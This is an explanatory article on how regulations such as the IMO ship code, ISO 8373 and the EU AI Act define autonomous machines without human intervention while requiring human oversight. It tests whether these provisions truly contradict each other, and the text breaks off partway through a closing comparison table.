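# Self-contradicting definitions of autonomy in AI and robotics regulation

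## How laws define autonomy and name human roles

Laws and technical standards for robots and AI usually define an autonomous machine as one that works without human intervention, input, or oversight. Many of the same texts then require someone to watch the machine, be able to stop it, or answer for the harm it does. The definition and the requirement can seem to contradict each other, and sometimes they do.

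In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a non-binding safety code for cargo ships that run some of their functions autonomously or by remote control. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines an autonomous navigation system as one that can navigate the ship, under specified conditions, "without human intervention". Under the code, every such ship should also have a human master, whatever its mode of operation, with "the means to intervene when necessary". Whether the two provisions conflict depends on whether "without human intervention" means that the system can navigate without people intervening, that people do not intervene during the voyage, or that they have no power to intervene.

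### The definition and the duty

A scope definition determines whether a law applies to a system. An oversight duty requires a person to watch a system, be able to step in, or answer for what it does. The duty binds only people whose machines already fall under the definition, so the two can conflict. Suppose a statute covers lawnmowers that cut grass "without human supervision" and requires their owners to supervise them. An owner who obeys now has a supervised mower, which the statute does not cover.

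Few drafters write a definition this bare, but its elements are common. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), reprints the definition of artificial intelligence that the US Congress enacted in 2018 for the Department of Defense. The definition's first branch covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". The other four branches don't mention oversight, so having an attentive person supervise a system would rarely take it out of the definition. If a statute had only the first branch, that supervision could be enough to exclude the system.

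A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers things legislators had no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses things they meant to regulate. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*, gives an example of each. In 2017 New York's city council set up a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems", and one city agency objected that the task force's definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. Over its eighteen months, the task force narrowed its goal from examining how the city used such systems to deciding which systems should count. The under-inclusive example is the OECD's early definition of AI, which covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That arguably left out software that generates pictures or text, and drafters in the European Union added "content" to their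 own version.

A definition of autonomy based on the absence of people can cover both too much and too little. A loose statute might include an airbag, because it inflates without human intervention. A strict court might decide that a self-driving test car isn't autonomous because its safety driver brushes the wheel once an hour. Reusing these definitions makes the problem worse. Legislative staff told the editors of the Aspen handbook that they often reuse earlier definitions, whole or lightly changed, in laws with quite different goals, and the assumptions behind the original wording tend to get lost.

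### The people in the text

When drafters still give a person a role alongside an autonomous machine, the name for that person varies by industry. The most general is *operator*. The current edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) robotics vocabulary, ISO 8373, is ISO's *Robotics* (2021), which defines the operator as the person whose job is to start, monitor and stop the robot's intended operation. A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), adds changing the robot's parameters and programs to that job.

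Road traffic law calls the human a *driver*, and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have one. Chesterman (2019) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* that modern transport law generally assumes a driver, pilot or captain. Some laws make this assumption explicit, as in jurisdictions that define a ship as a "manned" vessel. More often it is implicit, either because legislators never imagined a vehicle without such a person or because they needed someone to hold accountable.

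A *remote pilot* flies a drone from a distance or, with a more capable aircraft, watches the flight and takes over if something goes wrong. In the ship code, a *remote operator* is a qualified person who runs some or all of a ship's functions from a centre away from the ship. In engineering, a *supervisor* gives a computer instructions, watches it carry them out and steps in from time to time.

The *master* is the person in command of a ship. The term is hard to adapt to autonomous ships because command has never required doing the work oneself. *MASS – Where is the Master?*, an article in the Nautical Institute's magazine *Seaways*, argues that a master could have little to do in normal operation and still hold every power and tool needed to take over, and that such a master does not make the trial of an autonomous ship any less autonomous. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* reports that an earlier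 review of the maritime rules identified the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" as a high-priority question, especially for ships with nobody aboard.

All these jobs can also be described in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete its action until that person acts, for instance by approving it. A person *on the loop* watches a machine that proceeds by itself, and can stop it. *Out of the loop* is the least precise term. Some writers use it when nobody is watching, and others only when nobody could stop the machine even if they were watching. All three terms describe a person's position relative to one action, so a single machine can have someone in the loop for one function and nobody in or on the loop for another.

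### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers distinguish three similar words for machines that work by themselves more carefully than legislators do, though not perfectly. An *automatic* device gives a fixed response to a known trigger, as a thermostat does. A task is *automated* when a machine has taken it over from people and follows a procedure set in advance. A machine is *autonomous* when it chooses its actions from what it senses, in conditions its designers did not script one by one. The draft ISO robotics vocabulary roughly follows these distinctions. In automatic mode a robot executes programmed tasks, and in autonomous mode it accomplishes an assigned mission "without direct human intervention". The word "direct" leaves room for somebody to supervise. ISO also defines a semi-autonomous mode between the two, in which a person and a program give inputs at the same time and either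 may override the other, the person to steer and the program to avoid a collision.

The line between automatic and autonomous systems is unclear. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) classes airbags and pacemakers as computer autonomy because they must act faster than any person could, though most engineers would call an airbag automatic. Chesterman's own categories also overlap. He defines automated functions, such as cruise control, as those a driver supervises while staying in active control, and an autonomous vehicle as one that can take decisions without the driver's input, possibly with no driver at all. The first definition depends on whether somebody is supervising and the second on what the vehicle is able to do, so a car can meet both.

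Chesterman's opening example is a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman describes the vehicle as operating autonomously, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Uber expected her to step in if necessary, but the system had no means of alerting her, and police concluded that she had most likely been watching a streamed television show. Chesterman later classes the same car as "in theory" Level 2 on the car industry's scale, which means the driver must monitor the road throughout. Both descriptions are defensible, so a statute that applied to "autonomous vehicles" without defining the term would leave a court to choose between them.

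Autonomy meant self-government before it had any of these uses. The Greek roots mean "self" and "law", and the word first described cities that made their own laws. Kant applied it to persons who bind themselves by principles they can rationally endorse, and doctors and judges mean something close to this when they speak of a patient's autonomy. Robots that are autonomous in the engineering sense don't govern themselves in this way, because they pursue tasks that somebody else set. Much of the sense of paradox comes from the older meaning. A guardian who can overrule an adult's every choice takes away that adult's autonomy, but a robot can still find its way across a warehouse when an engineer has the power to stop it.

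### A scale for undersea robots

The idea that autonomy comes in degrees can be traced to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts had published a list of what "men" do better and what machines do better, and for years designers treated each task as belonging to one or the other. Sheridan and Verplank were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, where the work had to pass back and forth between a person on the surface and a computer, and they proposed ten levels. In the wording that Shneiderman reprints, the computer at level 5 carries out its own suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 10 it decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human.

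The scale describes how a person and a computer divide a piece of work, but it doesn't mark where a legal category should begin. The phrase "without human intervention", for example, clearly excludes level 5, where the human has to approve, and seems clearly to include level 7, where the computer acts and then reports. Level 6 could go either way, because a person who lets the veto period lapse has not intervened but could have. If a drafter instead followed the scale's own use of "autonomously", only level 10 would qualify, and no supervised machine could ever be autonomous.

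According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank offered the levels to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not, and never intended them as guidance for design. In 2000 he remarked, with some concern, that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". A law's scope definition, however, needs the same either/or distinction that the scale was meant to break down, because a law either applies to a machine or does not.

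The best-known refinement of the original scale came 22 years later, in 2000, when Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. One system could then sit high on the scale for one stage and low for another. The ship code's definition of a "control action" repeats those four stages almost word for word. Other industries made their own scales. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) lists one for spacecraft that runs from "manual" to "autonomous thinking spacecraft", alongside the six driving levels of SAE, the engineering society that sets standards for the car industry. Engineers still use levels much as Sheridan did. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a level is one variant of a design, defined by the set of actions open to the automation.

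Shneiderman argues that a single scale from human control to computer control forces a trade-off that designers need not make, so he puts the two on separate axes. A modern camera or a lift does nearly everything by itself, yet its users think of themselves as operating it. If he is right, and for cameras he plainly is, then engineers can meet a law that requires both a highly autonomous machine and a human with real control over it. Whether a given definition still covers the machine once the human has that control is a separate question, which depends on the definition's wording.

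### The wording that spread

ISO 8373 has the typical wording. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and the 2025 draft keeps this definition unchanged. Because the definition describes an ability, a robot remains autonomous even while an operator stands by to stop it, and the same vocabulary can define an operator without contradiction. A robot needs only "a degree of autonomy", which assessors can judge by the quality of its decisions and its independence from humans. That works for a vocabulary, but a legislator who borrows the definition to set a law's scope still has to say how much independence is enough. The meaning also changes if the legislator leaves out the word "ability" when copying the definition.

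Chesterman complained in 2019 that people routinely describe AI systems as autonomous, and blame gaps in regulation on that autonomy, while giving "surprisingly little attention" to what the word means. Legislators have written many more definitions since then, so the complaint now applies more to what the definitions say than to a lack of them. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, finds the same neglect in the scholarship on AI law, where writers treat the definition as a side issue although the scope of the whole regulation depends on it.

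O'Shaughnessy describes two kinds of definition that drafters can choose between. A human-based definition compares machines with people, as when the US Department of Defense refers to tasks that "normally require human intelligence". It is vague, but it lasts because it does not depend on any particular technique. A technical definition lists a system's inputs and outputs. Companies and courts can apply it with some confidence until the technology changes and the definition leaves some systems out, as the OECD's did. O'Shaughnessy suggests that the legislature write the broad definition and regulators issue precise ones for particular uses. This has been harder in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. Congress can still give an agency this job, but it must do so expressly.

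"Without human intervention" is a human-based definition, but it defines the machine by a person's absence rather than by comparison with a person. Unless the drafter ties the phrase to the machine's ability, as ISO does, the same car with the same software can be autonomous when the driver's seat is empty and not autonomous when the company puts an employee in it.

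## The argument that the definitions contradict themselves

Several writers have criticized these laws for defining autonomous machines as ones that work without people and then requiring people to oversee them. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, writes that the ship code's demand for human oversight "seems to contradict" its definition of an autonomous ship, and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists a "Human Oversight vs. System Autonomy Paradox" among the problems companies meet in complying. It quotes a concern that the EU AI Act's oversight duty may be incompatible with AI agents, programs that pursue goals by acting independently. *Humanwashing* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in a 2023 British government white paper, which describes autonomy as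 making decisions without the "ongoing control of a human" while its case studies imply that human oversight should reassure people.

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The law covers systems that operate without human involvement.
2. The law requires human involvement in every system it covers.
3. So no system can be both covered by the law and compliant with it.

### Testing the premises

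Premise 1 is false of some laws. The Iowa Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices*, a chapter of the state code on robots that carry goods along pavements, defines the device as one whose technology lets it operate "with the remote support and supervision of a natural person". A robot therefore remains covered by the law when its company supervises it.

Premise 2 is often false because of the word "every". The EU AI Act defines AI systems broadly, but its oversight article, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), applies only to high-risk ones. Even if the oversight requirement contradicted the definition, other AI systems could still be covered by the Act and comply with it. The British white paper imposes no legal duties. The ship code calls for a human master on every ship, but it is non-binding, so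 a ship without one departs only from a recommendation. IMO drafted the code so that it could later become mandatory, in which case premise 2 would hold for ships.

Even if both premises hold for some law, the conclusion may not follow, because "human involvement" can mean something different in each. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, count everything from direct control to light supervision as user involvement. A statute could cover machines that nobody directly controls and require somebody to supervise them lightly, and one machine could satisfy both provisions. The argument therefore works against a particular law only if the law's definition rules out the same kind of involvement that the law requires.

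### Four readings of "without a human"

On the *capability reading*, "autonomous" means the machine can do the task without a person, whether or not one is present. On the *conduct reading*, it means no person takes part in the task, which nobody can know until the task is over. On the *monitoring reading*, it means no person is watching the machine as it works. On the *exclusion reading*, it means no person can step in.

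People disagree about whether capability counts as autonomy. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil rates its AI agents twice, once for what an agent can do and once for what the company allows it to do. They compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval. In their scheme, capability only sets an upper limit on the autonomy the company may grant. Feng and colleagues go further and define autonomy by how far developers design an agent to work without its user, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy. US weapons policy leans towards counting capability as autonomy. According to the Future of Life Institute, it recognises "human-supervised" autonomous weapons, which can operate entirely by themselves but are designed so that operators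 can step in and end an attack.

Evaluations also mix up the readings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on tests of capability. What an agent can do may differ greatly from what it does in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An outside evaluator, METR, had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted, and only about one stretch of work in a thousand ran longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time.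 Still, the company concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

In the same study, new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Under the conduct reading, whether experience made the agent more autonomous depends on whether approvals or interruptions count as acting on the task.

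Setting the four readings against the three kinds of oversight duty gives twelve pairs.

| "Autonomous" means | Duty to watch | Duty to be able to step in | Duty to answer for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the machine can do the task alone | Compatible: a watcher doesn't reduce what the machine can do | Compatible: the machine keeps its ability when someone can stop it | Compatible: an owner can answer for a machine that needs no help |
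| Conduct: nobody acts on the task | Compatible: watching is not acting on the task | Compatible: the person may hold the power without using it | Compatible: liability requires no action during the task |
| Monitoring: nobody is watching | Contradiction | Compatible: an alarm can summon someone who wasn't watching | Compatible: an absent owner can still be liable |
| Exclusion: nobody is able to step in | Compatible: a person can watch what nobody can stop | Contradiction | Compatible: the law can hold someone liable who had no power to prevent the harm |

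The column on answering for the outcome has no contradictions, because a person can be held responsible without doing anything to the machine during the task. Iowa's chapter treats the company as the operator whenever its robot is running, and the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* does the same for compliance with traffic laws. Holding a person liable for harm that nobody could have prevented may be unjust, but it does not contradict the definition.

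Two of the compatible pairs are less secure than they look in the table. Under the conduct reading, a journey is still autonomous if an employee watches all of it, but it stops being autonomous as soon as the employee brakes. A law that used this reading would stop applying to the journeys on which something went wrong. Under the monitoring reading, a person who isn't watching can step in only if an alarm alerts them early enough to act.

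An exclusion definition is consistent with a duty to watch. When a probe lands on Mars, engineers follow the landing from Earth, but signals take too long for them to change anything. A legislature would seldom want this pairing, because legislatures usually require watching so that somebody can intervene. A duty to both watch and intervene contradicts an exclusion definition.

### Two hundred deliveries

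Suppose a company's delivery robot makes 200 trips. Staff watch 150 of them through the robot's cameras, and on six of those they step in once. On four of the unwatched trips the connection fails completely, so nobody can see or reach the robot. On the other 46, staff could have taken control if something had prompted them to.

| Reading | Autonomous trips | Autonomous and watched | Autonomous and open to intervention |
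|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 200 | 150 | 196 |
| Conduct | 194 | 144 | 190 |
| Monitoring | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Exclusion | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The capability count includes the six trips on which staff stepped in, because it depends on what the robot can do, and a single intervention doesn't prove that the robot would have failed without it. If staff had rescued the robot on sixty trips, an inspector could reasonably doubt that it had the capability. A definition that refers only to an ability to work "without human intervention" doesn't specify how many rescues would show that the robot lacks that ability.

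Two of the three zeros in the table would appear for any company, because no trip can be both watched and unwatched, or both open and closed to intervention. The third, for watched trips under the exclusion reading, appears because the cameras and the controls failed together in this example. If only the controls had failed, staff could have watched all four trips.

If the law also requires the company to watch every covered trip, the company breaks that duty on 50 trips under either reading. The capability reading covers 200 trips, 50 of them unwatched. The monitoring reading covers only the 50 unwatched trips, so every trip it covers is a breach. It also leaves the 150 watched trips outside the law, which exempts them from any rules the law contains on speed, brakes or insurance.

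State laws on delivery robots mostly avoid this contradiction by describing the robot's equipment or abilities. Maryland's definition, in the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*, covers a device that can navigate "with or without the active control or monitoring of an individual". Virginia used nearly the same words, which the Virginia General Assembly's *VA HB2214* (2019) repeats. But under the Code of Virginia (2017), no such robot could use a pavement unless an operator was "actively controlling or monitoring" it. That rule, which Virginia later amended, would have allowed 150 of the 200 trips. Arizona requires only that a human agent be *capable* of monitoring or controlling the robot, which would allow 196. Neither state's duty contradicts its definition, and the 46-trip difference comes from whether the law requires someone to watch the robot or only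 someone able to.

### Contradiction, empty class and hard compliance

Critics use "paradox" and "contradiction" for three defects that need different repairs. In a *strict contradiction*, the definition rules out exactly what the duty requires, as in two of the twelve pairs. No technology or staffing can satisfy both, so the legislature has to change the wording.

An *empty class* is a legal category that nothing can lawfully belong to, because its definition and its duties cannot both be met. A strict contradiction creates one when the duty binds every member of the category without exception. If the duty binds only some members, only the part of the category it binds is empty. An empty class can also arise from two provisions whose wording doesn't clash. For example, a law might cover machines that complete each action within a tenth of a second of sensing a hazard, and require a person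 to approve each action after the machine has sensed the hazard. Nobody can read and approve a request in a tenth of a second, so no machine in the class can comply.

A definition that no compliant machine can meet doesn't force anyone to break the law, because people can comply by taking their machines outside the definition. The owner of the mower that cuts grass "without human supervision" can supervise it. In effect, the legislature has banned unsupervised mowers and set no rules for supervised ones. It may have wanted the ban, but a plain prohibition would have been clearer to owners.

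The third defect is a *tension*. People could in principle meet both the definition and the duty, but the machine's independence makes the duty hard to perform well. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a "paradox of autonomy and supervisability" in which highly autonomous systems tend to act faster than people can react, and their supervisors come to trust them too much. The suggested remedy is to slow the machine down or narrow the decisions it makes until a supervisor can keep up. Slowing the machine down would not help if the definition and the duty strictly contradicted each other.

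The Uber crash is an example of tension. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts from the accident investigation that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything from Vasquez. Uber expected her to hover her hands above the wheel without touching it, because touching it would switch the system off. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly a person's reaction time. The arrangement was not contradictory, since a car that can drive itself can also have a driver who watches the road, but it required a kind of attention that people are bad at sustaining.

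Requiring more participation doesn't always ease the tension. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that having a person approve each decision gives the strongest control, but is the slowest method and turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. The alleged incompatibility between AI agents and the EU AI Act also looks like this third defect. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the Act's oversight article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. An agent can work alone for an hour and still have someone who can overrule it, though that person may struggle to tell when to do so.

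### Degrees and functions

One reply to the argument is that autonomy comes in degrees, so a law can cover a fairly autonomous machine and still require some oversight of it. At the highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, the user only observes but still has an emergency stop. How well the reply works depends on what the scale measures. The University of Queensland's law school describes two measures for aircraft: how often a pilot needs to intervene, and how general the pilot's instructions can be. By the second measure, an aircraft that accepts "fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" has more autonomy than one that needs coordinates, altitudes and speeds. Oversight does not reduce this kind of autonomy, because a pilot can give that single instruction and then watch the whole flight.

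In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) hold that a system can become more autonomous only if outside direction or oversight becomes less frequent and weaker. The EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's "level of autonomy", among other things. Together, they seem to imply that more autonomy requires more oversight, which in turn reduces autonomy.

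Treating autonomy as a matter of degree can remove the contradiction, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose oversight runs from 0 to 1, autonomy equals 1 minus oversight, and the law requires oversight to be at least equal to autonomy. A system with no oversight has autonomy of 1 and breaks the law, while any system with oversight of 0.5 or more complies. The rule therefore limits autonomy to 0.5. Real oversight has no such units, but the calculation also shows when this reply fails. If the law's scope definition covers only systems with autonomy above 0.5, no covered system can comply. The definition must therefore include systems with less autonomy, but if it reaches very low on the scale, it also covers machines nobody meant to regulate.

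Another reply is that autonomy belongs to functions, not whole machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Human Control Over Autonomous Robots*, call a robot autonomous "at given tasks" if, once switched on, it can do those tasks without further human intervention. IMO's earlier review sorted whole ships into degrees of autonomy, the highest being a ship whose operating system makes its own decisions. The adopted code instead applies to each function separately, so a ship's steering can be autonomous while people run its engines.

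This answers anyone who thinks that a person on board makes a machine non-autonomous, but not Friedman, who already describes the code as covering ships on which at least some functions run without intervention. Friedman's doubt is whether a single function can be autonomous when people must oversee it. Dividing the ship into smaller functions doesn't help, because the oversight duty applies to every autonomous function, however small. The capability reading is a better answer. The adopted code calls a process autonomous if it is "designed and verified" to work without intervention under specified conditions, and a process can meet that definition even if a crew member has the power to override it.

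### Taking part and overseeing

The most careful reply separates oversight from taking part in the work. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose causal definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person is in the loop, in a *constitutive* role, if the process cannot produce its decision without the person's contribution. A person is on the loop, in a *corrective* role, if the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

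This difference separates levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At level 5 the computer needs a human's approval to act, which makes the human a gate, while at level 6 the human is a switch, with a limited time to veto the action. A human who watches and lets that time run out has made no causal difference to the decision.

Baum and Laux then define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the process and intervene if necessary, so that the risks from AI are substantially reduced. They conclude from this that the role of overseer does not make someone a necessary link in the default chain of decision. If they are right, a law can cover systems that reach decisions without human approval and also require that a human be able to intervene in each one. Both premises of the argument would then be true and its conclusion false.

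The reply defends fewer statutes than this suggests. It works if "without a human" means without a human gate. But a definition on the exclusion reading also rules out the switch, and one on the monitoring reading rules out the attention required of an overseer, so the argument still applies to those definitions.

The classification also depends on where the process begins and ends, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. Suppose the delivery robot stops at each main road until an employee clears it to cross. The employee is a gate if the process is the whole delivery, but at most a switch if the process is driving along the pavement. The definitions contain no rule for choosing the boundary, so a company and a regulator could each draw the one that suits them.

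For remote biometric identification, which includes picking faces out of a crowd, the EU AI Act's article on human oversight generally requires at least two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux class any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so under their test these verifiers are gates even though the article is about oversight. One could answer that the process ends when the computer finds a match, which leaves the verifiers outside it. But that answer relies on being free to choose where the process ends, and that freedom makes the test hard to apply. Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to explain the Act's terms, so the example counts more against using their test to interpret the Act than against the test itself.

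Machines that sometimes ask for help fit neither definition. A process has a gate only if no run can finish without the person, and a switch only if every default run can finish without them. A robot that completes most trips alone but stops to ask for help on a few has neither. Such machines are common. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baum and Laux also describe a notion for single outputs, under which a person can be necessary for one decision and not for the next. It would classify each of the robot's trips correctly, but a scope definition usually has to classify the robot as a whole.

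One person can also hold both roles, and Baum and Laux accept that this causes problems. An employee who must act for the process to run is part of the process, and may lack the distance to judge it. They suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or designing the system to show where the employee's judgment disagrees with independent benchmarks.

Chiodo and colleagues doubt that a stop switch is enough. They classify arrangements by how much a person's input can change the result, and call it "trivial monitoring" when the person can only stop the machine. Their example is a driver who can only follow or ignore the one route a program suggests. They argue that words such as "effective" in the EU AI Act must require more than this, though the Act doesn't state which arrangement would be enough. They think it should require at least that a person complete the decision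 at the end, and ideally that the person and machine work through it together.

That would be a duty to take part, which is not one of the three in the table, and it would contradict the conduct reading. A statute that covered only decisions on which nobody acts, but required somebody to help make each one, would not cover any decisions. On the wording of the Act, Baum and Laux have the better case, because the power to override a system is a power to correct it. Chiodo and colleagues have the stronger point about safety when the person who holds that power knows too little about the decision to use it.

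## Some independence from people: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes this autonomy as "some degree of independence" from people, along with "capabilities to operate without human intervention". The Act is closest to the capability reading because the recital qualifies the familiar phrase "without human intervention" with "some degree" and uses it to describe what the system can do.

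### An observation that became a condition

The wording comes from the OECD. Its original definition of an AI system ended with a separate sentence stating that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. This described AI systems in general, so no individual system could fail to meet it. In 2023 the OECD dropped the words "designed to operate" because readers might think they described one system whose autonomy changed over time. The sentence now reads that different AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

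EU legislators moved the older words into the definition itself, making them a condition each system has to meet. They also kept the ambiguity that the OECD had tried to remove, and it fits some products well. For example, the user of a programming agent may approve every action in the morning and switch approvals off in the afternoon. This is a single system with varying levels of autonomy, and Article 3(1) covers it at both times.

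The OECD's *What is AI?* describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. People can supervise the system at any stage, from design to operation. Supervision was therefore compatible with autonomy in the source the EU borrowed from.

### What the Commission counts as independence

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), from the European Commission, the EU's executive, explain the Act's definition phrase by phrase. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On autonomy, the Commission describes a range from systems in which people perform every task through manually operated functions to systems that can operate "fully autonomously", with no human involvement or intervention. The autonomy requirement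 excludes only systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention".

The Commission then distinguishes direct human involvement, such as manual controls, from indirect involvement, in which people use automated controls to delegate or supervise. Supervision counts as involvement, so a supervised system is not fully autonomous. But supervising a system involves much less than operating it by hand, so adding a supervisor can't take a system out of the Act.

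A system needs very little independence to qualify. A person can type in every input, as long as the system generates the output by itself, without anyone having "explicitly and exactly specified" the result. An expert system, which applies specialists' knowledge to a case and recommends something, also qualifies. Two paragraphs later, the Commission asks for "some reasonable degree" of independence but doesn't explain what "reasonable" adds.

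The Commission also claims that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and that the capacity to infer is "key to bring about" a system's autonomy. The reasoning seems to be that if a system works out its own outputs, nobody else has specified them, and to that extent it acts independently. The definition's list of outputs, which includes both recommendations and decisions, fits this reasoning. A recommendation may be a candidate to hire, whom people will then evaluate. If the recommendation takes effect automatically, the Commission calls it a decision. The definition therefore covers software whose every suggestion goes to a person for approval.

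### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The overseer must also be able to decide against using the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or similar. Apart from the double check on biometric matches, Article 14 requires only that the overseer be able to do these things, and does not generally require the overseer to act on each output.

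Article 14 requires the amount of oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system's autonomy therefore affects how closely people must be able to watch it, and under Article 3(1) it also affects whether the Act covers the system.

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, but Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are, or belong to, regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant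 date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The 2026 regulation goes further for robots, moving machinery into the part of the Act's product list to which Article 14 does not directly apply. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, to take effect by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit individual duties, including oversight, where existing safety law gives equal protection. The 2026 regulation did not change the definition of an AI system or the text of Article 14. No company has yet had to comply with Article 14, so complaints that it clashes with the definition are predictions about what will happen in a year or more.

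### A formula, a ranking tool and an agent

A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column of invoices seems to count as independent on the Commission's account. A person types in the figures, but the formula produces the total by itself, and the Commission allows an independent system to need manual input. Whoever wrote the formula arguably specified its output exactly, by fixing the answer for every possible column, but the same is true of an expert system that applies fixed rules, which the Commission accepts as independent. The formula stays outside the Act because it fails a different condition, inference. The Commission classes ordinary spreadsheet software as basic data processing, which follows instructions that people fixed in advance and does not infer anything.

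Suppose that an employer's software scores 300 job applications, and a recruiter reads every application and every score before choosing whom to interview. The software is an AI system, and its scores are close to the Commission's own example of a recommendation. It is also likely to be high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the recruiter's review does not change this. The law firm Arthur Cox reports the Commission's reason, which is that human involvement cannot change the purpose a provider intends for a system. The high-risk rules themselves require human oversight.

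The Act exempts listed uses from its high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) gives the example of sorting applications by grade. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants' suitability almost certainly does. The recruiter's review, however thorough, does not change this either.

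Suppose the employer replaces the scoring tool with a software agent that starts at six in the evening, reads the applications, looks candidates up, writes to the best ones, books interviews and stops at midnight. The agent easily meets the definition, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing definitions cover agents, although the Act has no separate category for them. Under the draft guidelines, as datalawgy describes them, regulators assess an agentic system as a whole, so the provider couldn't exempt the part that sorts applications while another part chooses among the candidates. From December 2027, Article 14 would require that somebody be able to oversee the agent during those six hours. An agent that spent the same six hours repairing the employer's payroll software would also be an AI system, but software repair is not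 on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

### Whether the autonomy condition excludes anything

Lawyers have complained that "some degree" of independence excludes almost nothing. In an article from the law firm Linklaters, Conventus Law points out that most computer programs run by themselves once written, and that Microsoft Word needs no continuing intervention from Microsoft. The table compares the Commission's two conditions for five machines.

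| Machine | Some independence from people | Infers, in the Commission's view | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane that moves only as its driver moves the levers | No | No | No |
| Spreadsheet total | Probably | No | No |
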